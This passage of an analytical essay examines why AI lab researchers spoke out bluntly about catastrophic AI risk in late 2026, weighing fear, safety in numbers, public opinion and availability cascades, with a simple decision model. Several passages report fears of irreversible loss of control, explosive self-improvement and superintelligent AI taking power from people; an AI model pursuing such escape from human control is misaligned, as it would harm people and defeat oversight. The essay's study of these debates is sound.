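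But other sceptics, including Hooker and Guerrero-Saade, gave their names. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, told the BBC there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. People also ask journalists for anonymity because of their employers' rules or their friendships, and someone who knew Coxon might not want to ridicule him by name. The BBC's interviews show that not everyone at the labs privately expected a catastrophe, but they don't establish that doubters were afraid.

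Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding a safety research company, gave the BBC a different explanation for the jokes. He said that people had talked about extinction for many years, and that AI workers had not suddenly decided the week before that AI would kill everyone. His account agrees with the employee's message about the group chat, although that message was explaining the cheering rather than the jokes.

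### Why people spoke in September

Many employees may have been worried for years, but the Hugging Face attack is the most likely reason they spoke when they did. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind gathered after the attack to discuss what to do. Coxon said that such incidents had increased his concern, though he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped".

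Some people had changed their minds. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast. He wrote this a few hours before Coxon's announcement, so he cannot have been following Coxon's example. Christiano, whom The Daily Beast had attacked as a "leading AI doomer" in 2024, joined OpenAI's board on 9 September. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports him saying that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People like Clark and Christiano may have spoken more bluntly simply because they had become more afraid.

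Safety in numbers explains Hubinger, Marks and the employees in the group chat better than greater fear does, because they presented their view as one that people at the labs already held. By September, even an Anthropic employee with a high threshold, in Granovetter's sense, could count more than 1,100 signatures, then a former colleague, then a team leader. Employees could see from the letter and the chats how many colleagues shared their concern, which may have mattered even before anyone spoke bluntly. Some workers joked to one another that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff on 10 September to help employees work together to hold companies to their commitments.

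The executives' approval came too late to have started the warnings. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, by which time Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Steele and Kirsch had all spoken. However, Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July letter, so its staff had reason to expect tolerance. Wiblin argues that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. An AI company that punished a respected researcher for a warning might lose several more, so such researchers have some protection even if their chief executive is unsympathetic.

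The public had also become more receptive. Lichtenberg points out that a majority came to oppose data centres in early 2026, and that by September surveys by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov both found at least 71 per cent of respondents against having one nearby. People who already disliked AI companies were readier to believe that those companies were reckless. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, who had complained about "artificial roadblocks" to AI development, called the risk "scary as hell". A researcher who had expected politicians to laugh at her could see them taking the subject seriously.

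Lichtenberg also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the "availability cascade" that Kuran later described with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. A cascade could also make agreement look more widespread than it was. Hubinger, though, had led research on the problem, so he is unlikely to have got his opinion from a popular post.

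Under the earlier decision rule, blunt speech and attacks can increase together. After attacks doubled p, the researcher's blunt warning had a net value of minus 10 and her mild one 5. Suppose the Hugging Face attack raises r, the chance that people take the blunt warning seriously, from 0.3 to 0.4, and her colleagues' support reduces c, the harm from being called a doomer, from 100 to 80. The blunt warning is now worth 8 and the mild one 6, so she speaks bluntly even though critics are just as likely to attack her. Neither change would be enough alone. The label still reduces the value of speaking bluntly, and without it she would have done so sooner.

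### October and November

The attacks of September were largely a response to the warnings, so the two naturally rose together. What people said afterwards is a better test of whether the attacks silenced anyone, and by that test the best-known figures did not retreat. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected their statements in November. Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expected AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. His September statement had been milder and had no such timeframe.

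Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and staff, which gives its employees a reason to be tactful. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a report that METR published on 5 November. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary, so outsiders could not check much of the basis for the alarm. Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

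Mother Jones added that even in this community, most people thought the extreme dangers were more likely a few years away than a few months. The most frightening quotations came from a small circle that includes a married couple, Christiano and Cotra. People with calmer views may have been just as candid but received less attention.

According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Coxon pledged to donate his equity, presumably his OpenAI shares, around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November. By late November Amodei was defending himself against people who called him a doomer and also against critics who thought he was not worried enough. These critics thought Anthropic itself might cause a catastrophe, and accused it of "Handoverism", meaning that it planned to let superintelligent AI take power from people. Amodei replied at length on X, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

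Many employees were even more candid when they spoke anonymously. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the story relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, including some over whether to train new models at all. Confidentiality could easily explain the difference, because someone who describes an unreleased model discloses a company secret as well as an opinion.

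It is too early to say whether anyone has been penalized for speaking in September. Trump's aides had advised against a meeting with Amodei because he was "a little too weird" for the president, but that was months before his essay, so the essay cannot have been the reason. Any later setback may be as hard to interpret as Achiam's at OpenAI. An employee who misses a promotion, or whose calls an official stops returning, may not know why, and she has little to gain by telling a reporter.
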